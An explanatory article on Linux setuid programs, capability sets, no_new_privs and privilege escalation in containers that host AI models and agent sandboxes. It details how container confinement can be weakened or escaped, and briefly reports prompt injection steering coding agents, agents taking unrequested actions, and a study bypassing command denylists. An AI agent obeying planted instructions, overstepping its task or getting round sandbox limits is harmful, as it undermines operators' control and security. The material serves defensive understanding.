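# Setuid programs, Linux capabilities and privilege escalation in containers that run AI models

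## What are setuid programs, capabilities and containers?

Linux is the operating-system kernel on most servers that run AI models, and much of its work is restricting what programs can do. An ordinary program cannot read another user's private files, load code into the kernel or change the system clock. A program that can do such things has privilege, and gaining privilege is called privilege escalation, which is often legitimate. Linux offers two everyday ways to do it. A process can execute a file that has the setuid bit set, or it can hold one or more capabilities, the separate units into which Linux divides the administrator's powers. Operators now run much of their server software in containers, which limit both methods through rules that are older than containers and, in some cases, older than Linux.

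### User IDs and root

Every account on a Unix system has a number called a user ID. When someone creates a file, the system records their user ID as the owner's, and every process (a running program) carries the user ID of the person it runs for. *On the Security of UNIX* (1977), by Unix co-creator Dennis Ritchie, describes how the system compares these IDs to control access to files. If the process's user ID matches the file owner's, the owner's permission bits determine whether the process may read, write or execute the file. If the IDs differ but the process belongs to the file's group, the group's bits apply. Otherwise, the bits for everybody else apply. Linux still works this way for most files.

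A Linux process has four user IDs. The real user ID identifies the owner of the process, and the kernel uses the effective user ID to decide what the process may do. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* describes two more. The saved user ID lets a program temporarily give up its effective ID and restore it later. The filesystem user ID is specific to Linux and normally changes with the effective ID. All four are usually the same.

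User ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator. On a traditional Unix system, a process whose effective user ID is 0 skips the permission checks. Hallyn and Morgan (2008) explain in *Linux Capabilities* that any usable system needs some override of this kind. Somebody has to back up everyone's files and delete the files of people who have left. The login program has to switch one of its processes to the identity of the user who has just typed a password, and that operation has to be privileged because otherwise any program could take on any identity. Unix met all these needs with a single user ID, 0. Ritchie acknowledged the drawback, calling the very idea of a super-user "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme".

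### The setuid bit

Ordinary users sometimes need some of root's privileges, and the standard example is changing a password. Linux keeps password data for all accounts in one file, /etc/shadow, which ordinary users can neither read nor write. To change a password, a user has to alter one line of that file without reading or changing the others. Permission bits cannot grant access to a single line because they apply to the whole file.

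A setuid program is an executable file with a mode bit that makes it run with the file owner's user ID, whoever starts it. The owner can be any user, but the setuid programs that matter for security mostly belong to root. One of them is passwd, which lets users change their own entries in /etc/shadow even though they can't write to the file directly. When a user starts passwd, the kernel finds the setuid bit and changes the process's effective user ID to root's, which is 0, so the process can write to /etc/shadow. The real user ID remains the user's own, and passwd reads it to refuse changes to anyone else's entry. The privilege ends when passwd exits, and the shell from which the user ran it never has it.

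Setuid comes from Bell Labs, where Ritchie applied for a patent on it in July 1973. The resulting patent, Ritchie's *Protection of data file contents* (1979), gives the example of a file that records how much computer time each user has consumed. Each user may see only their own figures, so the file's owner supplies a setuid program that reads the caller's real identity and returns only the matching records. The kernel runs the program with all of the owner's authority, and only the program's own code limits it to the permitted use.

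Setuid programs are hard to write securely. According to *Privileged Programs*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, the adversary is the person running the program, who controls both its input and the environment variables, open files and resource limits it inherits. One example in the slides is a caller who sets the maximum size of any file passwd can write to zero before running it. Ritchie had already described a simpler failure, in which an early version of the Unix mail program ran setuid root without checking whether the sender was allowed to read the file being sent, so people could mail themselves other users' private files.

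The same slides show a search of one Linux machine that found 18 setuid programs. They include su and sudo, which let one user act as another, and most of the rest mount devices or edit account data. Container images built from ordinary Linux distributions tend to include some of these programs, whether or not the application uses them.

A setuid program's privilege comes from the file's owner and mode, so an ordinary user who copies the program does not copy the privilege. Hallyn and Morgan demonstrate this with ping, a small tool that tests whether another machine answers. An ordinary user's copy belongs to that user, lacks the setuid bit and fails immediately. An attacker with an ordinary account therefore cannot simply create a setuid-root program, and has to find an existing one that has a flaw or that somebody has left writable.

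### Why Linux divided root's powers

Ping also shows the problem with granting root's powers as a single unit. It has to build network packets by hand, which Linux traditionally did not let unprivileged processes do, so distributions shipped it as a setuid-root program. It needed only one network permission but ran with the power to overwrite any file and insert code into the kernel. Anyone who found a suitable programming error in ping might use it to get a root shell.

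Work on a remedy was under way by 1997. *Linux-Privs* (Morgan, 1997), a draft specification for the kernel, described the aim as separating identity from privilege. Linux 2.2, the current version by early 1999, included the first form of capabilities. When a process tried to set the clock, for example, the kernel now checked whether the process had the capability CAP_SYS_TIME switched on, instead of checking for user ID 0 (Tobotras, 1999, *Linux Capabilities FAQ 0.2*). CAP_CHOWN covers changing the ownership of files, CAP_NET_RAW covers the packets ping sends, and the full list in the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* has grown to 41 entries. According to the manual, an attacker who takes over a program that holds a few capabilities should be able to do less damage than if the same program had been running as root. A subverted ping with only CAP_NET_RAW can send malicious packets, but it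 cannot directly touch other people's files.

The name causes some confusion because, in computer science, a capability is a token that identifies an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. The handle a Unix program receives when it opens a file is a fair example. A Linux capability is a part of root's privilege and doesn't identify an object. Tobotras explains that the name came from a draft POSIX standard for Unix-like systems that its committee abandoned after more than ten years.

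The division is less clean in practice. Linux 2.2 could not attach capabilities to an executable file. The kernel gained that ability only in version 2.6.24, so for years the setuid bit remained the usual way to give a program any privilege. Old software was also written on the assumption that root can do everything, and by default the kernel still supports this. When root executes a file, or when anyone executes a setuid-root file, the kernel acts as if that file carried every capability. On a modern system, running a setuid-root program is therefore another way to acquire capabilities.

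Capabilities differ in how much power they grant, and holding one can be a way to gain others. The Columbia University slides give the example of a process that may ignore write permissions. It can overwrite a program that a more privileged user will run later, and so gain that user's privileges. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that, according to the Linux man-pages, it can plausibly be called "the new root". How dangerous a process is therefore depends more on which capabilities it holds than on how many.

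### What a container is made of

The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines containers as a form of operating-system virtualization combined with application packaging. The package, called an image, bundles an application with the libraries and other files it needs. When an operator starts a container, the host machine runs it as ordinary Linux processes, under the same kernel as everything else on that machine. Unlike a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, a container is isolated only by restrictions on its processes.

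Those restrictions come from several parts of the kernel:

- Namespaces determine what a process can see, so that each container has its own list of processes and its own network connections.
- Control groups ration memory, processor time and disk traffic, so that one container cannot starve the others.
- Capabilities limit what even root can do inside the container, because the software that starts it can withhold most of them.
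- A seccomp filter limits which system calls (the requests that a program makes to the kernel) a process can make, as DevPath's *MAC and Seccomp* describes for Docker.
- Security modules such as AppArmor and SELinux enforce a policy that the administrator sets and that the owners of files cannot waive.

Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, turns on a selection of these features whenever it starts a container. It also drops all but a short list of permitted capabilities. The features do different jobs. According to Docker's documentation, control groups don't keep one container away from another's data, but they do stop a container from exhausting the machine's resources. Namespaces were added to the kernel over several releases up to July 2008, while control groups arrived in 2.6.24, the same release that allowed capabilities on files. The kernel has no single setting that turns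 on a container, so an operator can tell little about how a program in one is confined without knowing the container's settings.

### Root in the container, power over the host

Two quite different events go by the name of privilege escalation in a container, and people often run them together.

One form of privilege escalation is becoming root inside the container. Suppose a process running under an ordinary user ID exploits a flawed setuid program in the image and gains effective user ID 0. It can now read and alter nearly everything in the container, including other processes' keys and data. But it still has access only to the container's own files and processes, and it lacks any capabilities the operator withheld. If these include the ones for mounting filesystems and loading kernel modules, root in the container can do neither. Docker argues that these limits make it much harder for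 an intruder with root in a container to do serious damage or reach the host.

The other event is gaining power over the host, which means changing files outside the container, controlling processes that do not belong to it, or running code in the kernel that all the containers share. This requires a failure or gap in the confinement itself, but not necessarily a setuid program. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw known as Leaky Vessels, in which the program that sets up containers left open a handle to a directory on the host, and a crafted container could reach the host's files through it. The Docker daemon, the background service that starts containers, is another such gap if the operator is careless about who can control it. It normally runs as root, and anyone who can send it commands can start a container with access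 to the host's entire file tree.

Having root in the container still tends to make the host easier to reach, partly because of how user IDs work. By default, user ID 0 in a Docker container is also user ID 0 to the host's kernel. Docker can map it to an unprivileged ID on the host with a user namespace, a kernel partition in which user IDs are translated, but the operator has to turn this on. If the operator has shared a host directory with the container, file permissions still restrict an ordinary process inside, but a root process has the same user ID as the host's administrator and so gets the owner's access to the many files the administrator owns.

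The other reason is that root in the container has every capability on the permitted list, while a process under an ordinary user ID usually has none switched on. Each capability gives access to more kernel operations, and an attacker can try to exploit any mistake in how the kernel handles them. Docker says a primary risk is that its default capabilities and shared directories may not fully isolate a container, either on their own or in combination with a kernel vulnerability. How useful root in the container is to an attacker therefore depends on the settings, and it may be of very little use if user IDs are remapped, no host directories are shared and no capabilities are granted.

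### Processes that run models

Processes that run AI models are subject to the same rules as any others, but they differ in whose code they execute. An inference server loads a trained model and answers requests. A training job uses data to adjust a model's parameters, often running for days on many processors. In an agent, a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. The commands and programs that the model writes run in a tool sandbox.

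Someone has chosen the code that an inference server or a training job runs. That code may have bugs or include a malicious library, but an outsider who wants to attack the host through an inference server must normally first find a flaw that makes the server execute their instructions. Setuid programs and capabilities become useful to the attacker only after that.

A tool sandbox is built to run code that nobody has reviewed. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers on the security of AI agents describes coding agents that read files, run shell commands and call outside tools, in many deployments with little or no human confirmation of each action. An attacker who can influence the model, for instance by planting instructions in a web page or code repository that the agent will read, may get commands of his choosing executed without exploiting a software flaw. Some of the surveyed papers conclude that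 the system around an agent should treat the model as an untrusted component.

Even without an attacker, an agent can run something nobody asked for. One study in the survey found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. These agents overstepped their tasks, which is much less serious than breaking out of a container.

Operators commonly respond with a denylist, a list of commands that the agent may not issue. Another of the surveyed projects, ShellSieve, used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 denylists collected from public code, then tested the proposals by running them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi reports these figures without having rerun the tests. A denylist matches the wording of a command, and the same operation can be worded in many ways. The kernel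 checks user IDs and capabilities against the operation the process attempts, however the model worded the command.

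## How does executing a program raise or restore privilege?

A Linux process usually gains privilege when it calls execve, the system call that replaces the program it is running with another. The process keeps its process ID and most of its open files, but the kernel recalculates its capabilities and, if the new file has the setuid bit, changes its effective user ID. The resulting privileges depend on the capabilities the process already had, the file's capabilities and setuid bit, and whether the process runs as user ID 0.

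### Five sets on every thread

The kernel records capabilities for each thread, one of the sequences of instructions that a process can run side by side. Most programs give all their threads the same capabilities, so it is usually safe to speak of the process as a whole. The Linux man-pages define five sets:

- The effective set contains the capabilities that the kernel checks when the thread attempts a privileged operation.
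- The permitted set contains the capabilities that the thread may use. The thread can turn any of them on or off in its effective set.
- The inheritable set contains capabilities that the thread can carry through execve, but they normally take effect only if the new file has a matching mark.
- The bounding set limits the capabilities that executing a file can grant.
- The ambient set contains capabilities that pass through execve to an ordinary, unmarked program.

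A program can keep CAP_NET_RAW in its permitted set and turn it on in the effective set only while it opens a socket. A mistake elsewhere in the program then does less harm, although an attacker who runs their own code in the process can turn the capability back on. Removing it from the permitted set is a stronger measure, because the system call that edits these sets can only shrink the permitted one. According to the manual, a thread that drops a permitted capability can regain it only by executing a setuid-root program or a file that grants the capability. This exception is large on a machine with a dozen or more setuid-root programs, since each is a possible way to regain the capability.

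When a shell runs a command, it copies itself with the fork system call, and the copy calls execve. The copy starts with the same five capability sets as the original, so its capabilities don't change until it calls execve.

### What a file can carry

An executable file can have its own permitted set, inheritable set and single effective bit. The kernel grants a thread that runs the file every capability in the file's permitted set that is also in the thread's bounding set. It grants a capability from the file's inheritable set only if the thread's own inheritable set also contains it. The older names for the file's permitted and inheritable sets, "forced" and "allowed", make the difference clearer. The effective bit determines whether the program starts with its new capabilities turned on or has to turn them on itself.

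Attaching capabilities to a file requires CAP_SETFCAP, so when an ordinary user copies a program that has file capabilities, the copy has none. Similarly, a user's copy of a setuid-root program does not run as root.

### The calculation at execve

At each execve, the kernel computes the thread's new capability sets as follows. "Old" and "new" mark the thread's sets before and after the call, and "file" marks the sets attached to the executed file. AND means the capabilities in both sets, and OR means those in either.

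```
new ambient     = empty if the file is privileged, otherwise old ambient

new permitted   = (file permitted AND old bounding)
                  OR (file inheritable AND old inheritable)
                  OR new ambient

new effective   = new permitted if the file's effective bit is on,
                  otherwise new ambient

new inheritable = old inheritable

new bounding    = old bounding
```

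A file is privileged under these rules if it has capabilities, the setuid bit or the setgid bit, which is the equivalent of setuid for group IDs.

When a thread executes a file, a capability enters the thread's new permitted set if it is in the inheritable sets of both the thread and the file. It also enters if it is in both the file's permitted set and the thread's bounding set. If the file is unprivileged, the thread's ambient capabilities enter the new permitted set too.

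Suppose user 1000, who has no capabilities, runs a copy of ping with CAP_NET_RAW in its file's permitted set and the effective bit on. Ping gets no capabilities from the thread's inheritable set, which is empty, and it can't receive ambient capabilities because it counts as a privileged file. It gets CAP_NET_RAW from its file if the bounding set also contains it. Ping then runs with only that capability and still under user ID 1000, which is much safer than running it as root.

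These rules do not use the thread's old permitted set to calculate the new one. A process running under an ordinary user ID therefore loses its permitted capabilities when it executes an ordinary program, except for those that were also ambient. For the same reason, dropping a capability from the permitted set does not affect what the next executed file can grant.

### The special case for root

Most files on a Linux system carry no capabilities, so under these rules alone root would lose its powers whenever it ran a program. To preserve the traditional behaviour, the kernel makes an exception. If the real or effective user ID is 0, it ignores the file's permitted and inheritable sets and treats both as full. If the effective user ID is 0, it also treats the effective bit as on. The kernel applies this exception after acting on the setuid bit, so it also covers an ordinary user who runs a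 setuid-root program.

With both file sets full, the calculation becomes much shorter. Whatever the thread has in its inheritable set gets through, and so does whatever it has in its bounding set:

```
new permitted = old inheritable OR old bounding
new effective = new permitted
```

The ambient set adds nothing because a capability can be ambient only if it is also inheritable. Most processes have an empty inheritable set, so a setuid-root program they execute receives exactly the bounding set. The first process on a Linux machine starts with a full bounding set and its descendants inherit it, so the program receives every capability unless someone has reduced that set.

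When an ordinary user runs a setuid-root program whose file also has capabilities attached, the kernel sets the effective user ID to 0 but grants only the capabilities that the file's capability sets allow. Those sets can be empty, in which case the program runs with effective user ID 0 and no capabilities.

A process can also turn off the special treatment of root for itself with securebits, a group of per-thread flags introduced in Linux 2.6.26. SECBIT_NOROOT stops the kernel from granting capabilities at execve merely because a user ID is 0. SECBIT_NO_SETUID_FIXUP stops the kernel from adjusting a thread's capabilities when the thread switches between user ID 0 and another. SECBIT_KEEP_CAPS lets a thread keep its permitted capabilities when it gives up user ID 0, and the kernel clears this flag at the next execve. Another flag, SECBIT_NO_CAP_AMBIENT_RAISE, prevents a thread from adding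 ambient capabilities.

Each securebits flag has a lock that makes its setting irreversible, and child processes inherit both the flag and the lock. By setting and locking the right combination of flags, a program can ensure that it and all its descendants can gain capabilities only by executing a file that carries them. It must do this while it still has CAP_SETPCAP, which is required to change the flags.

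### Which dropped capabilities come back

Many servers start as root, do some setup and then switch to an ordinary user ID. Once the real, effective and saved user IDs are all nonzero, the kernel clears the thread's permitted, effective and ambient capability sets but leaves the bounding set unchanged. If the server, or an attacker who has taken it over, later executes a setuid-root program, the special case for root applies and the program receives every capability in the bounding set.

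Some programs give up root only partly, by changing the effective user ID but keeping 0 as the saved user ID. The kernel then clears the effective capability set but not the permitted set. The thread can switch its effective user ID back to 0 at any time without an execve, and the kernel then copies the permitted set into the effective set.

A process that drops a capability only from its permitted set and remains root gains very little protection. The special case for root applies to every program that root executes, so running an ordinary shell restores the capability if it is still in the bounding set.

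A thread with CAP_SETPCAP can drop a capability from its bounding set, but it cannot put the capability back afterwards. Both fork and execve preserve the reduced set, so every descendant has the same limit. To lose the capability immediately, the thread must also drop it from its permitted set, because the bounding set only affects what happens at execve.

According to Red Hat's *secure your containers one weird trick*, if the container software drops a capability before starting a container, the processes inside cannot get it back, even by executing a setuid program. This is true for a container that starts with an empty inheritable set. However, the bounding set does not limit capabilities that come through the inheritable set. Removing a capability from the bounding set prevents a thread from adding it to its inheritable set later, but doesn't remove it if it is already there. The process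 can then regain that capability by executing a setuid-root program, or a file with the same capability in its own inheritable set.

### Leftover inheritable capabilities in Docker

Before version 20.10.14, Docker Engine started containers with a non-empty inheritable capability set, according to an advisory from Moby, the open-source project behind the engine. Docker Scout's *CVE-2022-24769* includes the advisory.

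The mistake affected programs with inheritable file capabilities. An administrator might set these on a file so that running it grants a privilege only to selected users, whose sessions have the matching inheritable capability. In an affected container, every process had the matching capability from the start, so any user could gain the privilege by running the file. According to the advisory, the flaw mattered most for containers that rely on Linux users and groups to separate privileges inside the container.

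The fault did not let anyone out of the container. The inheritable set never contained more than the container's bounding set, so an unprivileged user could gain only capabilities that the operator had already allowed somewhere in the container. Docker Scout lists severity scores of 5.9 out of 10 from the US vulnerability database and 4.8 from Red Hat, both medium. The same fault also affected containerd, another program for running containers, and runc, the program that Docker uses to set up a container's processes. Sarai (2022) announced runc's fix in *CVE-2022-29162*, rated the problem low in severity and considered it not exploitable, so the project published the fix without an embargo.

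The flaw could have had a worse effect in a container that tightened its own limits after starting. Suppose its start-up script removed CAP_NET_RAW from the bounding set but left it in the inheritable set. A user who then executed a setuid-root program would have received the union of the two sets, including CAP_NET_RAW, so the removal would have had no effect. Neither advisory reports such a case, but it follows from the formula for root.

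Updating the engine did not fix containers that were already running. Operators had to stop, delete and recreate them to reset the inheritable set, according to the NVD entry *CVE-2022-24769*. Operators who could not update could have the container's first program clear the set with capsh, a tool for inspecting and changing capabilities. Moby credits Andrew Morgan, co-author of *Linux Capabilities*, with discovering the flaw.

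### One setuid program under three settings

Linux displays a capability set as a hexadecimal number in which each binary digit, or bit, represents one capability. Docker's default set is a80425fb. Its last digit, b, is 1011 in binary, so bits 0, 1 and 3 are on and bit 2 is off. The whole number has 14 bits on:

| Bit | Capability | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CAP_CHOWN | Changing the owner and group of any file |
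| 1 | CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | Ignoring read, write and execute permissions on files |
| 3 | CAP_FOWNER | Doing what only a file's owner may do, such as changing its permission bits |
| 4 | CAP_FSETID | Modifying a file without clearing its setuid and setgid bits |
| 5 | CAP_KILL | Sending signals to other users' processes |
| 6 | CAP_SETGID | Taking on any group ID |
| 7 | CAP_SETUID | Taking on any user ID |
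| 8 | CAP_SETPCAP | Reducing the bounding set and changing securebits |
| 10 | CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE | Using network ports below 1024 |
| 13 | CAP_NET_RAW | Building network packets by hand |
| 18 | CAP_SYS_CHROOT | Changing which directory a process sees as the top of the file tree |
| 27 | CAP_MKNOD | Creating device files and other special files |
| 29 | CAP_AUDIT_WRITE | Writing to the kernel's audit log |
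| 31 | CAP_SETFCAP | Attaching capabilities to files |

Decoding the number with capsh gives the same 14 names, as the blog post *Docker Runtime Capabilities* (2019) shows. The names also match the defaults listed in Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary*, a compliance rule that cites Docker's documentation. A revision of that documentation, *Split list of capabilities into those added by default and those not*, lists CAP_SETPCAP, CAP_MKNOD, CAP_AUDIT_WRITE, CAP_CHOWN and CAP_NET_RAW among the capabilities that Docker allows by default. CAP_SYS_ADMIN is bit 21, which is off in the number.

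A container that sandboxes an agent's commands might run as user 1000. A shell in that container has no permitted or effective capabilities, but its bounding set still contains all 14. *CAP_NET_ADMIN for non-root user in Docker container* (2023) shows the same pattern in a running container, where changing from root to an ordinary user emptied the permitted and effective sets but left the bounding set unchanged.

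From that shell, user 1000 executes a setuid-root program that has no file capabilities. The inheritable set is empty. The real user ID remains 1000 whatever the settings, but the rest of the result varies:

| Setting | Bounding set | Effective user ID | Permitted and effective sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's defaults | a80425fb | 0 | a80425fb, all 14 capabilities |
| Empty bounding set | 0 | 0 | Empty |
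| no_new_privs, default bounding set | a80425fb | 1000 | Empty |

Under Docker's defaults, executing the program takes the process from no capabilities to 14. If the program has a flaw that lets user 1000 run arbitrary code, that code can read and alter any user's files in the container, switch to any user or group ID, and send raw packets. It can't mount filesystems or load kernel modules, because the bounding set lacks the capabilities needed to do so.

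With an empty bounding set, a setuid-root program has no capabilities but still becomes user ID 0. In a typical image root owns nearly all the system files, so the program gets the owner's access to /etc/shadow, the configuration in /etc and the other programs installed in the container. If a file's permission bits deny its owner access, the program can change them, because an owner needs no capability to do so. It cannot override the permissions on another user's private files, give files to a different owner or switch to an unrelated user ID.

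How much an attacker can still do depends on the files, including any in a shared host directory, and on whether a process that has capabilities later executes a program the attacker has altered.

With no_new_privs, the program runs as user 1000, with no more access than the shell that started it. A program such as su still starts but cannot switch to another user. An operator can also empty the capability bounding set, so that a process that reaches user ID 0 by another route gains no capabilities at execve.

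### Programs that refuse to start

Reducing the bounding set can stop a privileged program from running at all. For example, if a container's bounding set lacks CAP_NET_RAW, a copy of ping that has this file capability and the effective bit set can't start. The execve call fails with EPERM ("operation not permitted"), even though the file's permission bits allow the user to execute it.

The kernel treats the effective bit as a sign that the program does not manage its own capabilities. The Linux man-pages call such a program "capability-dumb". It is usually an old setuid-root program converted to file capabilities without changes to its code. Because it cannot detect that it received fewer capabilities than it needs, it might attempt a privileged operation, miss the error and continue in an unsafe state. The kernel therefore refuses to run the program unless it has obtained every capability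 in the file's permitted set.

This check does not apply to setuid-root programs that have no file capabilities. If it did, none of them would start under Docker's default bounding set, which leaves out 27 of the 41 capabilities. Instead, they run with less privilege than their developers probably expected, and whether they work correctly depends on how well they handle errors.

When a sensible restriction on the bounding set prevents a program from starting, the resulting EPERM error can puzzle an operator. The operator can either allow the capability in the bounding set or, if the application works without it, remove the capability from the file. Turning off only the file's effective bit also lets the program start, but this makes sense only if the program is written to turn on its own capabilities.

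### no_new_privs

The bounding set limits capabilities but does not affect user IDs. The no_new_privs flag restricts how execve can change both. Once a thread has set the flag, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, execve does not let the thread do anything it could not have done without the call. The setuid and setgid bits no longer change any IDs, and file capabilities no longer add to the permitted set. Any thread can set the flag without privilege. The thread's children inherit the flag, it survives execve, and nothing can clear it.

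A caller can control parts of the environment in which a setuid program runs, and developers had been patching the resulting security problems one at a time. The dynamic loader, which loads shared libraries into a program, treats certain environment variables differently for setuid programs, because otherwise a caller could make a privileged program load the caller's own code. The kernel denies chroot to unprivileged users partly because they could use it to show a setuid program a false /etc/passwd. It also has special rules for ptrace, the interface that debuggers use to control other processes. Linux 3.5, released in 2012, introduced the no_new_privs flag as a general solution. The flag prevents execve from adding privilege, so a caller gains no privilege by interfering in these ways.

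The kernel accepts a seccomp filter only from a thread that has set no_new_privs or holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN. A filter remains in force after execve, so without this rule an ordinary user could install one that blocks a particular system call and then run a setuid-root program under it. If the program needed that call to give up root's identity and did not check whether it had worked, it would keep running as root. A sandbox that runs as an ordinary user can restrict its own system calls by setting no_new_privs first.

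The no_new_privs flag doesn't remove privileges a process already has. A root process with Docker's 14 capabilities keeps all 14 after setting the flag, and can pass them to the programs it executes. The blog post *docker capabilities and no new privs* (2019) therefore describes Docker's option for setting the flag as useful when a container runs as an ordinary user.

Whether a privilege counts as new depends on what the thread held just before execve. Docker used to empty the permitted and effective sets of a non-root container before running its first program. If the operator had turned on no_new_privs, file capabilities on that program then stopped working, because any grant would have enlarged an empty permitted set. Moby's *Do not drop effective&permitted set* (2023) keeps the sets full until the first program starts, so its file capabilities can take effect. If that program is an ordinary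 file, execve clears the sets, and the container's processes have no capabilities afterwards.

The flag does not control privilege changes that don't involve execve. A process with CAP_SETUID can still call setuid and become user ID 0. A process can also receive an open file from another process over a local socket and read it, even if it could not have opened the file itself. Even if every process under a given user ID has the flag, an attacker may still attack a more privileged process that lacks it. The kernel documentation says only that the flag reduces the attack surface, meaning the number of things an attacker can try, by ruling out direct attacks on setuid programs and files with capabilities.

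The no_new_privs flag can also interfere with security modules. SELinux gives each process a label that determines what it may access, and can change the label when the process executes a particular program. Administrators use this to confine a service more tightly than the launcher that starts it. The Linux kernel documentation warns that modules might not tighten their restrictions at execve when the flag is set, so a launcher that sets it before starting services may leave them less confined than intended. Tenable's audit file for Docker, *CIS Docker Community Edition L1 Docker v1.1.0.audit*, mentions only that the flag blocks changes to labels that allow more access than the current process has. It also states that Docker leaves the flag off by default. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the corresponding setting is allowPrivilegeEscalation, as *Configure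 a Security Context for a Pod or Container* explains.

### How the rules accumulated

Linux has had a bounding set since version 2.2.11, but at first the whole machine shared one. Removing a capability from it took that capability away from every program, including root's own maintenance programs, and only the machine's first process could put it back. File capabilities, added in 2.6.24, let a program gain privilege when it ran without being setuid-root. Any user who ran such a file could gain its capabilities, limited only by the machine-wide bounding set. The next release, 2.6.25, gave each thread its own bounding set, which is why two containers on one host can have different limits. Docker dates the release after that, 2.6.26, to July 2008. Linux 3.5 added no_new_privs to deal with user IDs and interference by the caller, which the bounding set did not cover.

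Passing on a capability for a legitimate reason was still difficult by then. Suppose a service runs as user 1000, holds CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE and wants to start a helper program that needs the same capability. An ordinary execve clears it. Adding the capability to the service's inheritable set makes no difference unless the helper's file also has it in its inheritable set. Adding it to the file's permitted set would grant it to everyone who can run the file.

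Linux 4.3, released in 2015, solved this with the ambient set. A thread can add a capability to this set only if the capability is already in its permitted and inheritable sets, and the kernel removes it from the ambient set if the thread drops it from either of those. The helper then receives the capability without needing any capabilities set on its file. Executing a file with capabilities, or a setuid program that changes the user ID, clears the ambient set, so the caller's ambient capabilities are not added to those the file grants.

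*CAP_NET_ADMIN for non-root user in Docker container* examined a container that ran as an ordinary user and to which the operator had added CAP_NET_ADMIN, which controls network interfaces and firewalls. The bounding set was a80435fb, Docker's default plus bit 12 for CAP_NET_ADMIN, but Docker had left the permitted, effective and ambient sets empty, so the application could not use the capability. Adding a capability to such a container only raises the limit on what executing a file can grant. The programs that can benefit are setuid-root programs and files marked with that capability, including any that an attacker knows how to exploit.

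## What does CAP_SYS_ADMIN permit, and how far does a user namespace confine it?

Docker leaves CAP_SYS_ADMIN out of its default set, and an operator who adds it to a container grants much more than one extra power. Its entry in the Linux man-pages has 31 items, and the manual describes even that list as partial. Most of the items fall into five groups:

- Mounts. A process can attach and detach filesystems, change the directory at the top of its file tree, manage swap space and set disk quotas.
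- Namespaces. It can create new namespaces, join existing ones and change the host name.
- Devices. It can perform administrative operations on disks and many other devices, and change the rules that determine which devices a control group may use.
- Tracing and seccomp. It can monitor performance and run small programs inside the kernel through a facility called BPF. It can also install a seccomp filter without setting no_new_privs, and read or suspend the filter of a process it is tracing.
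- Resource limits. It can exceed the limit on a user's processes and the system-wide limit on open files.

Some of these powers let a process undo parts of its container's isolation. Container software builds the container's file tree from mounts before the first program starts, often hiding parts of /proc and /sys or making them read-only. A process that can mount and unmount can change this setup. If it can also open the host's disk, it can mount the host's files. A device control group normally blocks access to the disk, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN also permits changing the group's rules. To join one of the host's namespaces, a process needs a handle to it, which it can usually get only if the operator has let the container see the host's processes.

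A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can suspend the seccomp filter of a process it is tracing only if it has no filter of its own, so this power is useless in a container where every process has one. Exceeding a resource limit mainly threatens the machine's availability.

A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN is still subject to the seccomp filter and the security module. For example, an AppArmor profile can forbid mounting regardless of the capabilities the process holds. The capability therefore doesn't guarantee a way out of the container, but containment then depends mostly on those two layers.

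### "The new root" and the attempts to split it

The manual calls CAP_SYS_ADMIN "the new root" because it grants a wide range of powers and because many privileged programs need it. A program that needs only one of the 31 items gets the rest as well.

Michael Kerrisk, who maintained the manual at the time, had made the same case with figures in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (2012). He counted 1,167 uses of capabilities in the Linux 3.2 source code, of which 451 were CAP_SYS_ADMIN. He then left out device drivers and code for processors other than x86, in case these had inflated the total. CAP_SYS_ADMIN still accounted for 167 of the remaining 552 uses, about 30%, compared with 23 of 147, or 16%, when Linux 2.2 introduced capabilities. In a 2019 comment on *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, he reported that the capability's share of all uses had risen from 38% to just over 45% in Linux 5.2.

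These figures count every check equally, whether it covers mounting or an obscure driver, so they don't measure danger. But they do show how likely a program that needs some privilege is to need CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

Kerrisk suggested, not quite seriously, renaming CAP_SYS_ADMIN to CAP_AS_GOOD_AS_ROOT. He blamed its breadth on developers choosing capabilities with little guidance and no coordination. A developer adding a privileged feature would look through the list of names, reason that system administrators would use the feature, and pick the capability with "admin" in its name.

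Kernel developers have moved some of its powers into narrower capabilities:

| Capability | Linux version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYSLOG | 2.6.37 | Privileged operations on the kernel's log, and viewing kernel addresses that a setting otherwise hides |
| CAP_PERFMON | 5.8 | Performance monitoring |
| CAP_BPF | 5.8 | Privileged BPF operations |
| CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE | 5.9 | Saving a running process and restoring it later |

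The manual still lists all four kinds of operation under CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Kerrisk explained that when a capability is split, the kernel has to accept either the old or the new one, because existing programs that hold only CAP_SYS_ADMIN would otherwise stop working. An operator can now give a monitoring tool CAP_PERFMON alone, but a container that already has CAP_SYS_ADMIN keeps the same permissions when a new kernel adds a narrower capability.

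Some of Kerrisk's readers doubted that splitting was worthwhile. One argued that forty capabilities that each amount to root are no better than ten, and that developers should separate only powers that are useful on their own and don't amount to root. Another didn't want to search each new kernel for powers his containers might have gained through a capability he had already granted. He preferred developers to put new features under CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which everybody already treated as dangerous. The manual advises developers to avoid CAP_SYS_ADMIN if they possibly can, but also to avoid creating a capability for a single use.

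In *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, a reply to the article, Serge Hallyn (2012) pointed out that even a capability this broad has an advantage over setuid root, because a program loses the capability when it executes another program. An attacker who makes it start a shell therefore doesn't get a root shell. This follows from the execve rules for an ordinary user ID, provided the capability isn't ambient. This protection doesn't help if the attacker's code runs inside the original program and uses the capability there.

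### Do other capabilities amount to root?

CAP_SYS_ADMIN may be only the most obvious example of a capability that amounts to full root. In *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution*, Brad Spengler (2011), the developer of the grsecurity kernel security patches, examined what an ordinary user could do with each of the 35 capabilities that Linux then had, taken alone. He judged 19 of them equivalent to full root. Some let the user change a program that root will run later, others expose root's password data, and CAP_SETUID lets the user become root.

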